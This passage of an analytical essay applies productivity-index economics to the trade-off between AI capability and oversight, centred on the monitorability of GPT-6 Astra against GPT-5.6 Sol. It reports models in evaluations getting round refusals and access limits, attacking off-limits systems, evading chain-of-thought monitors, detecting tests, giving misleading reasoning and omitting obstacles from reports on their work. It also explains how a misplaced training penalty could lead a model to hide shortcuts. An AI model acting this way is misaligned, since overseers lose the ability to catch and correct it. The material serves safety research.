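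The split depends on the assumed shapes of the two distributions. Acerenza and Rosas (2026), in *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier*, work out how far those assumptions can be relaxed before a conclusion about efficiency fails. The causes of inefficiency are also hard to identify. Centorrino and Parmeter (2026), in *Recent Advances in Causal Analysis of the Stochastic Frontier Model*, point out that this is because inefficiency is part of the error term, which standard causal methods were not designed to handle.

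### How secure the national results are

The first dispute over the 1994 study was about its assumption of constant returns to scale. In a 1997 comment, Ray and Desli objected that Färe and colleagues measured technical change with a constant-returns frontier but used a variable-returns frontier to split efficiency change into parts. If returns vary, the technical-change term may not measure how far the frontier moved at a given level of inputs.

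Suppose the best methods turn 10 units of input into 100 of output, and 20 units into 150. A country that goes from making 50 with 10 units to making 100 with 20 is no more productive, since it still gets 5 per unit. But its output rises from 0.5 to 0.67 of the true frontier, so an index based on that frontier shows a gain of a third. An index based on the best output per unit, 10, correctly shows no change. But if better methods raised the best output at 20 units from 150 to 170, the best output per unit would still be 10, so the technical-change term would not reflect the improvement. Both problems matter for AI, where extra computation tends to bring diminishing returns.

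Simar and Wilson (1998), in *Productivity Growth in Industrialized Countries*, objected that a frontier estimated from only 17 countries may be far from the true one. They used a bootstrap, which recalculates the index on many artificial data sets resembling the real one to see how much it varies by chance. Their data on labour, capital and real gross domestic product updated the 1994 data and ran to 1990.

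The average for the whole sample hardly changed, at 0.67 per cent a year compared with 0.70. But growth in the United States fell from 0.85 to 0.21 per cent, and Japan, the fastest in the original study, grew by only 0.10 per cent, which was not distinguishable from zero. Finland was now the fastest, at 2.57 per cent.

Average productivity changes were distinguishable from zero in 12 of the 17 countries. When Simar and Wilson split those changes into four components, only four of the more than 60 country estimates were distinguishable from zero. The data showed that productivity had grown in most countries but little about why. Explaining a change in oversight will also take more data than detecting one.

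### Two model generations, worked through

In the earlier two-generation example, the three models in generation A had capability and oversight scores of (50, 90), (60, 80) and (70, 60), and those in generation B had (60, 90), (70, 80) and (80, 60). Suppose each generation also includes a badly tuned model, at (48, 64) in A and (72, 54) in B, and every model uses one unit of compute.

The program measures A's middle model against B's frontier by mixing B's first two models. If the second model has share *w*, the mixture's capability is 60 + 10*w*, which must equal 60*η*, and its oversight is 90 − 10*w*, which must equal 80*η*. Adding the two equations gives 150 = 140*η*, so *η* is 1.071 and the distance is 0.933. The comparison point is about (64.3, 85.7).

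Measuring B's ambitious model against A's frontier means scaling (80, 60) down until A can match it. No A model has a capability above 70, so the scores have to shrink to (70, 52.5), and the distance is 80/70 = 1.143. The full set is:

| Model | Distance from A's frontier | Distance from B's frontier |
|---|---|---|
| A, middle (60, 80) | 1.000 | 0.933 |
| B, ambitious (80, 60) | 1.143 | 1.000 |
| A, badly tuned (48, 64) | 0.800 | 0.747 |
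| B, badly tuned (72, 54) | 1.029 | 0.900 |

For the change from A's middle model to B's ambitious one:

efficiency change = 1.000/1.000 = 1

technical change = [1.143/1.000 × 1.000/0.933]^(1/2) = 1.107

*M* = 1 × 1.107 = 1.107.

For the change between the badly tuned models:

efficiency change = 0.900/0.800 = 1.125

technical change = [1.029/0.900 × 0.800/0.747]^(1/2) = 1.107

*M* = 1.125 × 1.107 = 1.245.

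The badly tuned models improved by about 24 per cent, and roughly half of that gain came from the second model being closer to its generation's frontier than the first was to its own. The good models improved by about 11 per cent, all of it from the shift in the frontier.

These figures assume that mixtures of models are attainable. If a developer has to choose a single model, B cannot improve on (60, 80) by scaling up both scores together, because one B model has the same capability and another has the same oversight. The index for the good pair then falls to 1.069.

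### Reading the balance of outputs

The index for the good pair shows an 11 per cent improvement, although oversight fell from 80 to 60. A developer that moved from A's middle model to B's at (70, 80) would have gained capability without losing oversight, but its index would be lower, at 1.086. The Malmquist index measures how far outputs have expanded relative to the two frontiers, and does not depend on any judgement about which output matters more.

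Pure movement along the frontier does not affect the index. If a developer moves from (60, 80) to (70, 60) within generation A, every distance is 1 and so is the index, even though oversight has fallen by 20 points. An analyst has to look at the output mix to see this movement. In the good pair, oversight per point of capability falls from 1.33 to 0.75.

The analyst can also split the change in oversight. If the developer kept its old mix, the shift to B's frontier would take it from (60, 80) to (64.3, 85.7), a gain of 5.7 points of oversight. Moving along B's frontier to (80, 60) would then lose 25.7 points. The earlier example measured the shift from (60, 80) to (70, 80), so the loss along the frontier was 20 points. Both splits are valid, but they measure the shift in different directions, so anyone reporting how much oversight a developer gave up by choice has to state the direction.

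### When the frontier grows more in one direction

From A to B, the frontier shifted by different amounts depending on the mix of outputs:

| Capability : oversight | Shift of the frontier |
|---|---|
| 50 : 90 | 0% |
| 60 : 80 | 7.1% |
| 70 : 60 | 10.0% |
| 80 : 60 | 14.3% |

Economists call this biased technical change. Here the bias is towards capability. (The zero in the top row means only that B cannot raise both scores in proportion. It can still add 10 points of capability at an oversight of 90, and DEA needs a second step to find that kind of one-sided slack.)

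Färe, Grifell-Tatjé and colleagues, in *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index*, split technical change into a magnitude and two biases, one for inputs and one for outputs. Part of their motivation was a study of Spanish savings banks, in which the frontiers of different years often crossed. In the AI example, the magnitude is the shift along the old mix, 1.071. Compute is the same in both generations, so the input bias is 1. The output bias compares the shifts along the new and old mixes:

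output bias = [1.143/1.071]^(1/2) = 1.033.

Multiplying 1.071 by 1.033 gives back the technical change of 1.107.

The output bias is also 1 whenever the output mix stays the same, even if the frontier has shifted much further for one output than for the other. If the developer had released B at (64.3, 85.7), with the same output mix as A, the index would have been 1.071 and the output bias would have been 1. To find out whether new techniques favour capability, an analyst therefore has to measure the shift along several output mixes, including ones no developer has chosen.

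An average can even hide a loss. Suppose a new generation's frontier is 10 per cent lower along the old mix and 30 per cent higher along the new mix. Technical change, the geometric mean of the two shifts, is then (0.9 × 1.3)^(1/2) = 1.08. That looks like progress, but a developer that wants the old mix can no longer achieve what it could before.

Bias towards capability is not in itself a trade-off, because at every level of oversight that A can reach, B can be 10 points more capable. A fall in measured oversight, like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, could occur because the model moved along the frontier, because the frontier receded in oversight, or because the model fell behind a frontier that had not receded.

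### What happens with real models

Du (2026) applied the Malmquist index to language models in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, using price as the input and a quality score from 0 to 100 as the output. Between the first and last quarters of 2024, the index was 4.107, the product of an efficiency change of 0.994 and a technical change of 4.133. The frontier seems to have advanced fourfold in under a year, while the typical model just about kept pace with it.

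With one input, one output and constant returns, the frontier is the highest quality per dollar. Of 318 models in March 2026, only two were on it, both made by the company Liquid and priced at one cent per million tokens. Scores ranged from 35 to 95, less than a threefold difference, so no $10 model could score high enough to offset a price a thousand times higher. Over the year to the end of 2025, the index of technical change was exactly 1.000, meaning no change, even though OpenAI released its o3 reasoning model in that time, because the index was tracking the cheapest models.

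A generation with few models causes a different problem. If each generation in the worked example had only its released model, (60, 80) or (80, 60), each model would define its own frontier, and efficiency change would be 1 whatever had happened. Each model's distance to the other frontier would be 1.333, so the two distances would cancel and the index would be exactly 1 instead of 1.107. Even with several models, DEA scores each one with the weights most favorable to it, so any model that leads on one output counts as efficient. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which compares models' benchmark scores with their energy and water use, also scores each model with the weights most favorable to its peers. This makes the ranking more robust, but it does not fill in parts of the frontier that nobody has tested. Testers can fill in some of them by varying reasoning effort on a released model.

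In comparisons of more than two generations, multiplying the index for A to B by the index for B to C does not generally give the index for A to C. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of methods, describes versions of the index that avoid this by measuring every period against one global frontier. With these versions, the results for old generations can change whenever a new one is added to the data.

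Bounded scores are harder to deal with than physical quantities such as tonnes of steel. Multiplying every capability score by the same number leaves the index unchanged, but subtracting the same number from every score changes it. If the capability test is multiple choice with four options, guessing earns about 25 points out of 100, so a tester might reasonably subtract 25 from every score. In the worked example, this raises the index for the good pair from 1.107 to 1.153, although no model has changed. The maximum score also distorts the result. A score of 95 can rise by at most 5.3 per cent, so once models score close to 100 on capability tests, technical change will seem to favour oversight.

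Measuring distances in points instead of ratios stops the result from depending on where zero is set. *Operational Research* describes an additive counterpart of the Malmquist index that uses arithmetic averages. If distance is measured by changing both scores equally, A's middle model is 5 points inside B's frontier and B's ambitious model is 10 points beyond A's, so the average shift is 7.5 points with or without the subtraction. The choice of direction and the size of a point on each scale still affect the answer. The common capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks could help with the ceiling, but oversight has no such scale.

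Missing compute figures are another problem. Du could match training compute to prices for only 18 models, and price is a poor substitute for compute because it also reflects market power. DeepSeek sold its R1 reasoning model for $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Under constant returns, an error in compute causes a proportional error in the index. If B's models had used twice as much compute as A's, the index for the good pair would be 0.553 instead of 1.107. But constant returns are a bad assumption here, because they imply that A's recipe could double its scores by doubling its compute, which would raise oversight to 180 on a scale that stops at 100.

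Dropping the assumption can leave the program without a solution, because B then has no model small enough to compare with A's. Simar and Wilson ran into this problem for Ireland. Developers could fix both difficulties by disclosing their compute and training some new-generation models on old budgets. Without the compute figures, an analyst can still compare what two generations attain but cannot separate the effect of better techniques from that of bigger budgets.

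The most serious obstacle is that developers choose which models to release for commercial reasons. Suppose A's three good models are all public, but B's developer sells only the one at (80, 60) because customers pay for capability. Along the old mix, the estimated frontier shrinks by 25 per cent, although the true frontier grew by 7.1 per cent. Technical change is estimated at 0.926 instead of 1.107, with a strong apparent bias against oversight. An outsider would wrongly conclude that the new technique had made models harder to oversee. It had actually reduced the capability lost to oversight, but the developer had not used it.

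No statistical method can recover the missing models from the released ones, so someone has to build and test models that are not meant for sale and that favour oversight. OpenAI did some of this when it trained a family of models to study monitorability. Outside evaluators could do more if developers gave them access to unreleased models and training settings.

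## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: comparing two generations

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested how well a monitor could read each model at several levels of reasoning effort, so there are several data points for each generation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework, and it scored 64.7 on a benchmark of clinical questions, compared with 60.5 for Sol. It also did better than Sol on most alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within the limits people set for it, but it was harder to monitor.

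### Better behaved and harder to read

Many of the alignment tests give a model a task that would be easier to finish by breaking a rule. The main exception to Astra's good results came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which simulated hard cybersecurity exercises and checked whether the model attacked outside software projects. The last row of the table shows the institute's figures for both models, as reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

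| What the model did | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system when stuck on a very hard problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in a simulated workplace | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Drew a serious flag in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |
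| Completed a simulated attack on an outside software project | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The coding result depends on the kind of oversight that got worse, because OpenAI had a monitor judge each model's chain of thought to decide whether it had misbehaved in those tasks. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 37 per cent of Astra's, Astra would have drawn fewer than half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. This is less of a worry when the misconduct is an action that testers can see, such as attacking the off-limits system.

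Astra was also more likely to notice that it was being tested. In the coding simulation, its reasoning mentioned this in 9.6 per cent of runs, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had mentioned a suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. However, a model that writes less may have suspicions it doesn't write down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned suspicions of being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high effort setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

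OpenAI measured monitorability with its 2025 suite and the same score, adding the later correction for noise and a few newer tests. The conditions were non-adversarial, meaning nobody tried to make the models evade the monitor. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and final answers, or everything.

When the monitor was given only the chain of thought, Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths, and the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Astra also scored lower at most output lengths when the monitor was given everything. It scored higher when the monitor was given only actions. On two tests this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. On another, Astra scored higher only because it hid a violation less skilfully than Sol.

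Most of the loss in chain-of-thought monitorability came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and was more often empty or nearly empty. At medium effort, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test. On three tests, the gap largely closed when Astra wrote more. On two others, one about destructive actions and one about patients' opinions in health questions, Astra scored lower even when it wrote as much as Sol. There, OpenAI's changes to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change.

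Sol was also the monitor in these tests. It may have read its own style of writing most easily, which would favour Sol, but it may also have overlooked its own evasions, which would favour Astra. Repeating the tests with a monitor from another company would help to show whether either bias is large.

Under adversarial conditions, where OpenAI instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra generally succeeded more often than Sol.

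### Along the curve or off it

Monitorability generally rises with the length of the reasoning, so each model has a curve relating the two. If Astra had the same curve as Sol, it would score lower only because it wrote less, and a developer could undo the drop by making it write more. A lower score at equal length means that Astra's curve is below Sol's at that length.

These invented figures show how the two can combine. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the monitor never raises a false alarm, so its score is the share of misbehaviour it catches.

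| Setting | Reasoning tokens | Capability | Misbehaviour caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, low effort | 1,000 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Sol, medium effort | 2,000 | 62 | 0.70 |
| Sol, high effort | 4,000 | 70 | 0.80 |
| Astra, low effort | 500 | 70 | 0.30 |
| Astra, medium effort | 1,000 | 76 | 0.48 |
| Astra, high effort | 2,000 | 82 | 0.62 |
| Astra, highest effort | 4,000 | 88 | 0.76 |

Write *m*_S(*L*) and *m*_A(*L*) for the scores of Sol and Astra at length *L*, and *L*_S and *L*_A for the lengths the two models actually write. The change in score from Sol to Astra is then

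*m*_A(*L*_A) − *m*_S(*L*_S) = [*m*_S(*L*_A) − *m*_S(*L*_S)] + [*m*_A(*L*_A) − *m*_S(*L*_A)].

The first bracket is movement along Sol's curve and the second is the shift between the curves. At medium effort the score falls by 0.22, from 0.70 to 0.48. Shortening Sol's reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 would account for 0.10 of the fall, and the shift accounts for the other 0.12. As with the productivity index, the split depends on which change we take first. If we measure the shift at 2,000 tokens instead, it is 0.08, and the movement along Astra's curve is 0.14.

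OpenAI's results contain both parts, since Astra wrote less and also usually scored lower than Sol at the same length. But empty chains of thought can make a curve seem to move when it hasn't. Suppose that at medium effort Astra writes nothing on 30 per cent of problems and about 1,430 tokens on the rest, for an average of 1,000. Suppose also that its reasoning is exactly as informative as Sol's at the same length, so the monitor would catch about 65 per cent of misbehaviour on the problems where Astra writes something. The monitor catches nothing from an empty chain, so overall it would catch 0.7 × 0.65, or about 46 per cent. Sol's figure at the same average length is 60 per cent.

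OpenAI checked for this at short lengths by removing the empty chains and matching the rest. Astra was then no worse than Sol on one test and only slightly worse on another. It remained clearly worse on a third, which gives models coding tasks they cannot complete honestly. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold and partly to Astra's mildly euphemistic wording. The two tests where Astra still did worse than Sol at long lengths are therefore the best evidence that its curve really moved, though they are only two tests from a larger suite.

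When a given model writes less, its answers are cheaper and faster, but it usually becomes both less capable and harder to monitor. Moving along this curve is therefore not the same as moving along the Pareto frontier of capability and oversight.

### Why equal length is not equal capability

At 4,000 tokens, the invented Astra is only 0.04 behind Sol, but it is also 18 points more capable. Because Astra needs fewer tokens to do the same work, comparing the two at equal length does not show what happens to oversight when someone replaces Sol with Astra.

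Length is probably also part of the causal path. If a new design lets a model do more work silently, the model writes less and the monitor has less to read. Matching on length removes this effect from the comparison.

Researchers would match capability by running Astra at low effort and Sol at high effort, then keeping the pairs with equal pass rates. In the example, both settings score 70. The monitor catches 80 per cent of Sol's misbehaviour and 30 per cent of Astra's, a gap more than ten times as large as the one at 4,000 tokens. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in 2025 within a family of models it had trained for the purpose. For Sol and Astra, it would have to measure capability and monitorability at the same settings, then retest the matched pairs on new problems. The two models may match over only a narrow range of capability. In the example, they overlap only at a score of 70.

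Even this match does not show how far the frontier moved, because that depends on the token budget, which a fair report would have to include. A developer who needs a capability of 70 and can use 4,000 tokens can run Astra at its highest effort, where the monitor catches 76 per cent. At that budget, the best attainable oversight for a capability of at least 70 has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.76. The fall to 0.30 affects people who use Astra's efficiency to save tokens. Many customers may well do that, since Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes businesses complaining about the high price of frontier models.

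### Three explanations for the drop

Astra differs from Sol in several ways at once, so no comparison of the two finished models can show which difference mattered.

The Information, a technology news site, reported in September that Astra uses recurrent depth, and according to Fortune the method applies to part of the architecture. An ordinary language model passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. With recurrent depth, information from a later layer goes back to an earlier one, so the model uses some layers two or more times before it writes each token. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. The concern is that the model does more unwritten computation for each token.

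The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) covers the dispute that followed. AI safety researchers said Astra appears to do less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

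That reply limits how much looping Astra can contain, but it doesn't establish how much the depth changed from Sol. If GPT-4 has a depth of 100 units, a model within a factor of two of it has between 50 and 200. If the statement also covers Sol, Astra could be as deep as Sol or up to four times as deep. Understanding AI also reports a worry that later models might loop far more if a modest amount has worked well.

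OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's increase in controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning. That increase is a narrower effect than the overall drop in monitorability. OpenAI also found that it was correlated with Astra's greater ability to work without writing. So the architecture could still have lowered monitorability in another way, if it helped the model do more of its work without writing.

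A second explanation is that Astra is more capable, so it finds more problems easy and has less need to write out its steps. Understanding AI says this may be part of the reason, but that the drop also seems to be a by-product of recurrent depth. Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, co-wrote a later OpenAI study that predicts more intelligent models will be harder to monitor. But Korbak does not treat the loss as one developers must accept. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, for reasons the two sides dispute, the three wrote that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while still relying on it for safety.

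Astra's base model, the model after pretraining but before further training, was probably better than Sol's. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi discusses the figures OpenAI released for its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved since GPT-5.3, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2. The figures are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI measured perplexity on a small amount of text and the models may divide text into tokens differently.

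The third candidate is post-training. OpenAI reports that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The company is "fairly confident" that the training did not directly reward or penalise the content of Astra's reasoning to any significant extent. Training can still change how a model reasons indirectly, for instance if short chains of thought earn as much reward as long ones.

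These explanations overlap because recurrent depth can make a model more capable, and OpenAI could use some of that capability to shorten the reasoning. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would need to train versions of Astra that differ in one respect, such as whether they use loops, and compare them at equal capability. Outsiders can do this on a small scale by training their own models with different depths of looping.

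### What Astra can do without writing

Another measure does not use a monitor. Testers prevent the model from reasoning in text and see which tasks it can still do. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more tasks in this condition than earlier models could, including tasks that demand an immediate number, where the model cannot move its reasoning into the answer or its tool use.

Researchers often summarise such results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. OpenAI cites AISI tests suggesting that the time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra had 8.6 times better odds of doing a reasoning task without writing than the next best model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

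When one model's odds of success are 8.6 times another's, the difference in their success rates depends on the other model's rate. If the other model succeeds 10 per cent of the time, its odds are 1 to 9, and 8.6 times those odds is a success rate of about 49 per cent. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the same ratio gives a rate of about 99 per cent.

Turning the odds into a time horizon takes a further assumption. A simple model has the odds of success on a task of length *t* equal to (*h*/*t*)^*s*, where *h* is the horizon and *s* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If two models have the same *s*, an odds ratio of 8.6 means that their horizons differ by a factor of 8.6^(1/*s*):

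| Steepness *s* | Effect of doubling the task length | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | odds fall by about 29% | 74 |
| 1 | odds halve | 8.6 |
| 2 | odds fall by three quarters | 2.9 |

The same test result could therefore mean a threefold lead or a seventyfold one. All these figures also depend on human working time being a good guide to how many steps a model needs. A person may spend ten minutes looking up facts that a model recalls at once. Such silent recall doesn't threaten oversight in the way that ten minutes' worth of silent planning might.

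The horizon measures what a model could do without written reasoning, which may be more than it does that way in normal use. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off. For an overseer, the horizon is roughly the task length above which a model needs to reason in writing. If it rose from 3 minutes to 30, a model could do a 20-minute task without leaving a trace in its reasoning, but a two-hour task would usually still require writing. Whether oversight is getting worse overall depends on how long harmful tasks take. If sabotage that matters takes a skilled person a day, even a tenfold rise leaves a wide margin, but another two or three such rises would not.

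### OpenAI's study of the whole training process

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published its own account of the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The paper examined the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and data generated by other models. Korbak and Pachocki both co-wrote it. According to Inc. Russia, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

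The study uses two proxies as its outcomes, capability without written reasoning and controllability, instead of the monitorability score. In the controllability tests, a model answers questions while following an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase. A model with little control over its reasoning would probably also struggle to hide anything in it. Long chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent.

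The factors affected the proxies differently. Lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing out their steps, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls the proxies imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought "as we scale toward more intelligent systems".

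In September, OpenAI denied that the architecture caused the rise in controllability. That may well be right, but the finding on architecture makes the denial look less complete, because the architecture may still have reduced monitorability by improving silent reasoning.

The pretraining result comes closest here to showing that capability itself reduces oversight, because predicting text well is a standard measure of capability. OpenAI's 2025 experiment, which had a cleaner design, also suggested this. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models built on better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and argues that architecture changes can add to the effect. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how base model quality relates to this ability in its own models.

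A correlation across generations cannot establish the cause, but comparing earlier OpenAI models could help identify it. On thezvi's reading of the perplexity figures, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar base models, but OpenAI trained them very differently afterwards. If the two do equally well without written reasoning, the base model is probably the main cause. If GPT-5.5 does far better, later training or some other change must matter too. The models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 allow a similar check, since overall capability rose enormously while perplexity stayed about the same.

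The inference from the proxies to monitorability is weaker. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A model may also be able to solve a problem silently and still write out its reasoning. OpenAI's conclusion is a reasonable forecast for models built roughly as they are now, but it does not cover models trained specifically to keep their reasoning informative.

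### Oversight lost and recovered in training

Bakker and Anwar tried to do that. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The measure is mutual information, the amount by which reading the chain reduces uncertainty about what the model will do:

*I*(chain; output) = *H*(output) − *H*(output | chain),

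where *H* is uncertainty in bits. If a model's answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the chain lets an observer be 90 per cent sure either way, about 0.47 bits remain, so the chain carries about 0.53. The reward needs no monitor and no labels saying which answers are bad, so the model does not learn to please a particular monitor.

The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable after earlier training. One had been trained to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three, so further training at least partly reversed the losses without a change of architecture. Astra's loss may be different, since nobody caused it on purpose and some of it may come from the base model. Applying a similar training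 stage to Astra, and measuring capability before and after, would show how much of the lost monitorability can be recovered and how recovering it affects capability.

A mistake in training could also reduce oversight. A developer might mean to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally apply the penalty to what the model writes in its reasoning. The model might then stop mentioning its shortcuts while taking just as many. A monitor would find fewer shortcuts in the reasoning, and the developer could mistake this for better behaviour.

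The same recipe without the misplaced penalty would produce a model that was just as capable and easier to oversee, unless the penalty happened to improve task performance. The faulty model would therefore lie inside the frontier, but an outsider comparing it with a weaker predecessor might blame the lost oversight on its greater capability. This makes OpenAI's statement that it is fairly confident no such pressure affected Astra important to the comparison, and outsiders cannot check that statement from the released model.

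### GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the decline seems to have continued. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

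This second drop fits the capability explanation, since OpenAI's base models have kept improving, but it is weak support because the two releases are not fully independent observations. GPT-6.2 probably shares much of GPT-6's architecture and training recipe, so whatever made GPT-6 harder to monitor is likely to be present in GPT-6.2 too.

AISI also used GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor to check records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it read only the record of actions, and 51 per cent when AISI added the full chain of thought. If the rate of false alarms stayed the same, the extra material would have lowered the monitorability score by about two fifths.

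In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions. OpenAI has not reported how many records AISI used or explained why the monitor got worse. The monitor may have failed to flag some actions because the reasoning contained a plausible justification for them. AISI raises another possibility, that models from the same family share blind spots. Testing a monitor from another company would help distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

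## Looped language models: changing the architecture on purpose

GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, but it differs from its predecessor in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate how looping affects oversight. In small open models, researchers can change the number of loops and keep everything else the same. There is reason to expect an effect, based on why ordinary models need to write out their reasoning.

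### Why long problems force a model to write

A transformer with 48 layers processes each token in 48 sequential stages. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but when each step of a calculation depends on the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete in one pass. To continue, the model has to write a token, which re-enters at the first layer so that the next pass can start where the last one ended.

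Suppose a problem has 3,840 steps that must happen in order, and each layer of a model completes one step. A 48-layer model needs 80 passes, so it writes about 80 tokens. If developers improve the model without adding layers, it can solve longer problems of this kind only by writing more. On this argument, capability and readable reasoning increase together.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) makes the relation between writing and computation exact. Let *n* be the length of the input. Write CoT(*r*) for the yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve with about *r* written tokens, and TIME(*r*) for those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *r* steps. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

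TIME(*r*) ⊆ CoT(*r*) ⊆ TIME(*r*² + *n*²).

The left side means a model can run any program by writing about one token per step. The right side limits what *r* tokens can achieve. If a problem takes *n*³ steps, *r*² must be at least about *n*³, so the model has to write at least about *n*^1.5 tokens. For an input of 10,000 tokens, that is roughly a million, ignoring constant factors.

The theorem assumes that the numbers inside the model have about log *n* bits, and that attention is divided equally among the positions with the highest score, whereas real models spread it more smoothly. It also describes what some setting of the weights could do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that most of this literature covers what transformers can express, not what they can learn, so a trained model may have to start writing much sooner than the theory requires.

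Xin's box-swapping task is probably a case of this. Results from the 1980s imply that a circuit of fixed depth can follow any number of swaps among four boxes, though theorists believe it can't do so with five or more. The models' failure to do four swaps silently therefore reflects what they had learned, and better training might fix it.

The theorem also guarantees only that the model writes tokens, which could be in a private code that people can't read.

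### What is proved and what is still conjecture

Some problems are known to require a model to write intermediate tokens, because a single pass over an input of length *n* can do only about *n*² steps' worth of work. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved a much finer result, that raising any reasonable budget of *r* tokens, where *r* is at least *n*, to *r*^1.01 lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before.

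To prove this, Le and colleagues assume the opposite, that a budget of *n*^1.01 tokens is no better than a budget of *n*. Adding blank symbols to an input makes it longer, which increases the model's token budget. They use this to show that *n*^1.02 would then be no better either, nor *n*^1.03, and so on up to *n*^9. But this contradicts the two inclusions above, which, together with a classical theorem that computers can do more with more time, imply that *n*^9 tokens are better than *n*. The proof doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. However, it doesn't identify an everyday problem that needs the extra tokens, and it doesn't apply to budgets smaller than *n*.

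These proofs depend on the amount of work a problem takes, while the argument about serial depth depends on the order of the steps. It holds that even a problem with few steps may force a model to write if the steps cannot be done in parallel, but this is unproved. Without written reasoning, transformers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines as the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote of their inputs. With a polynomial number of written tokens, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), they can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether two points in a network are connected is in P and seems to be outside TC⁰. But nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, and if the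 two were equal, every step-by-step calculation of polynomial length could be replaced by a shallow parallel one.

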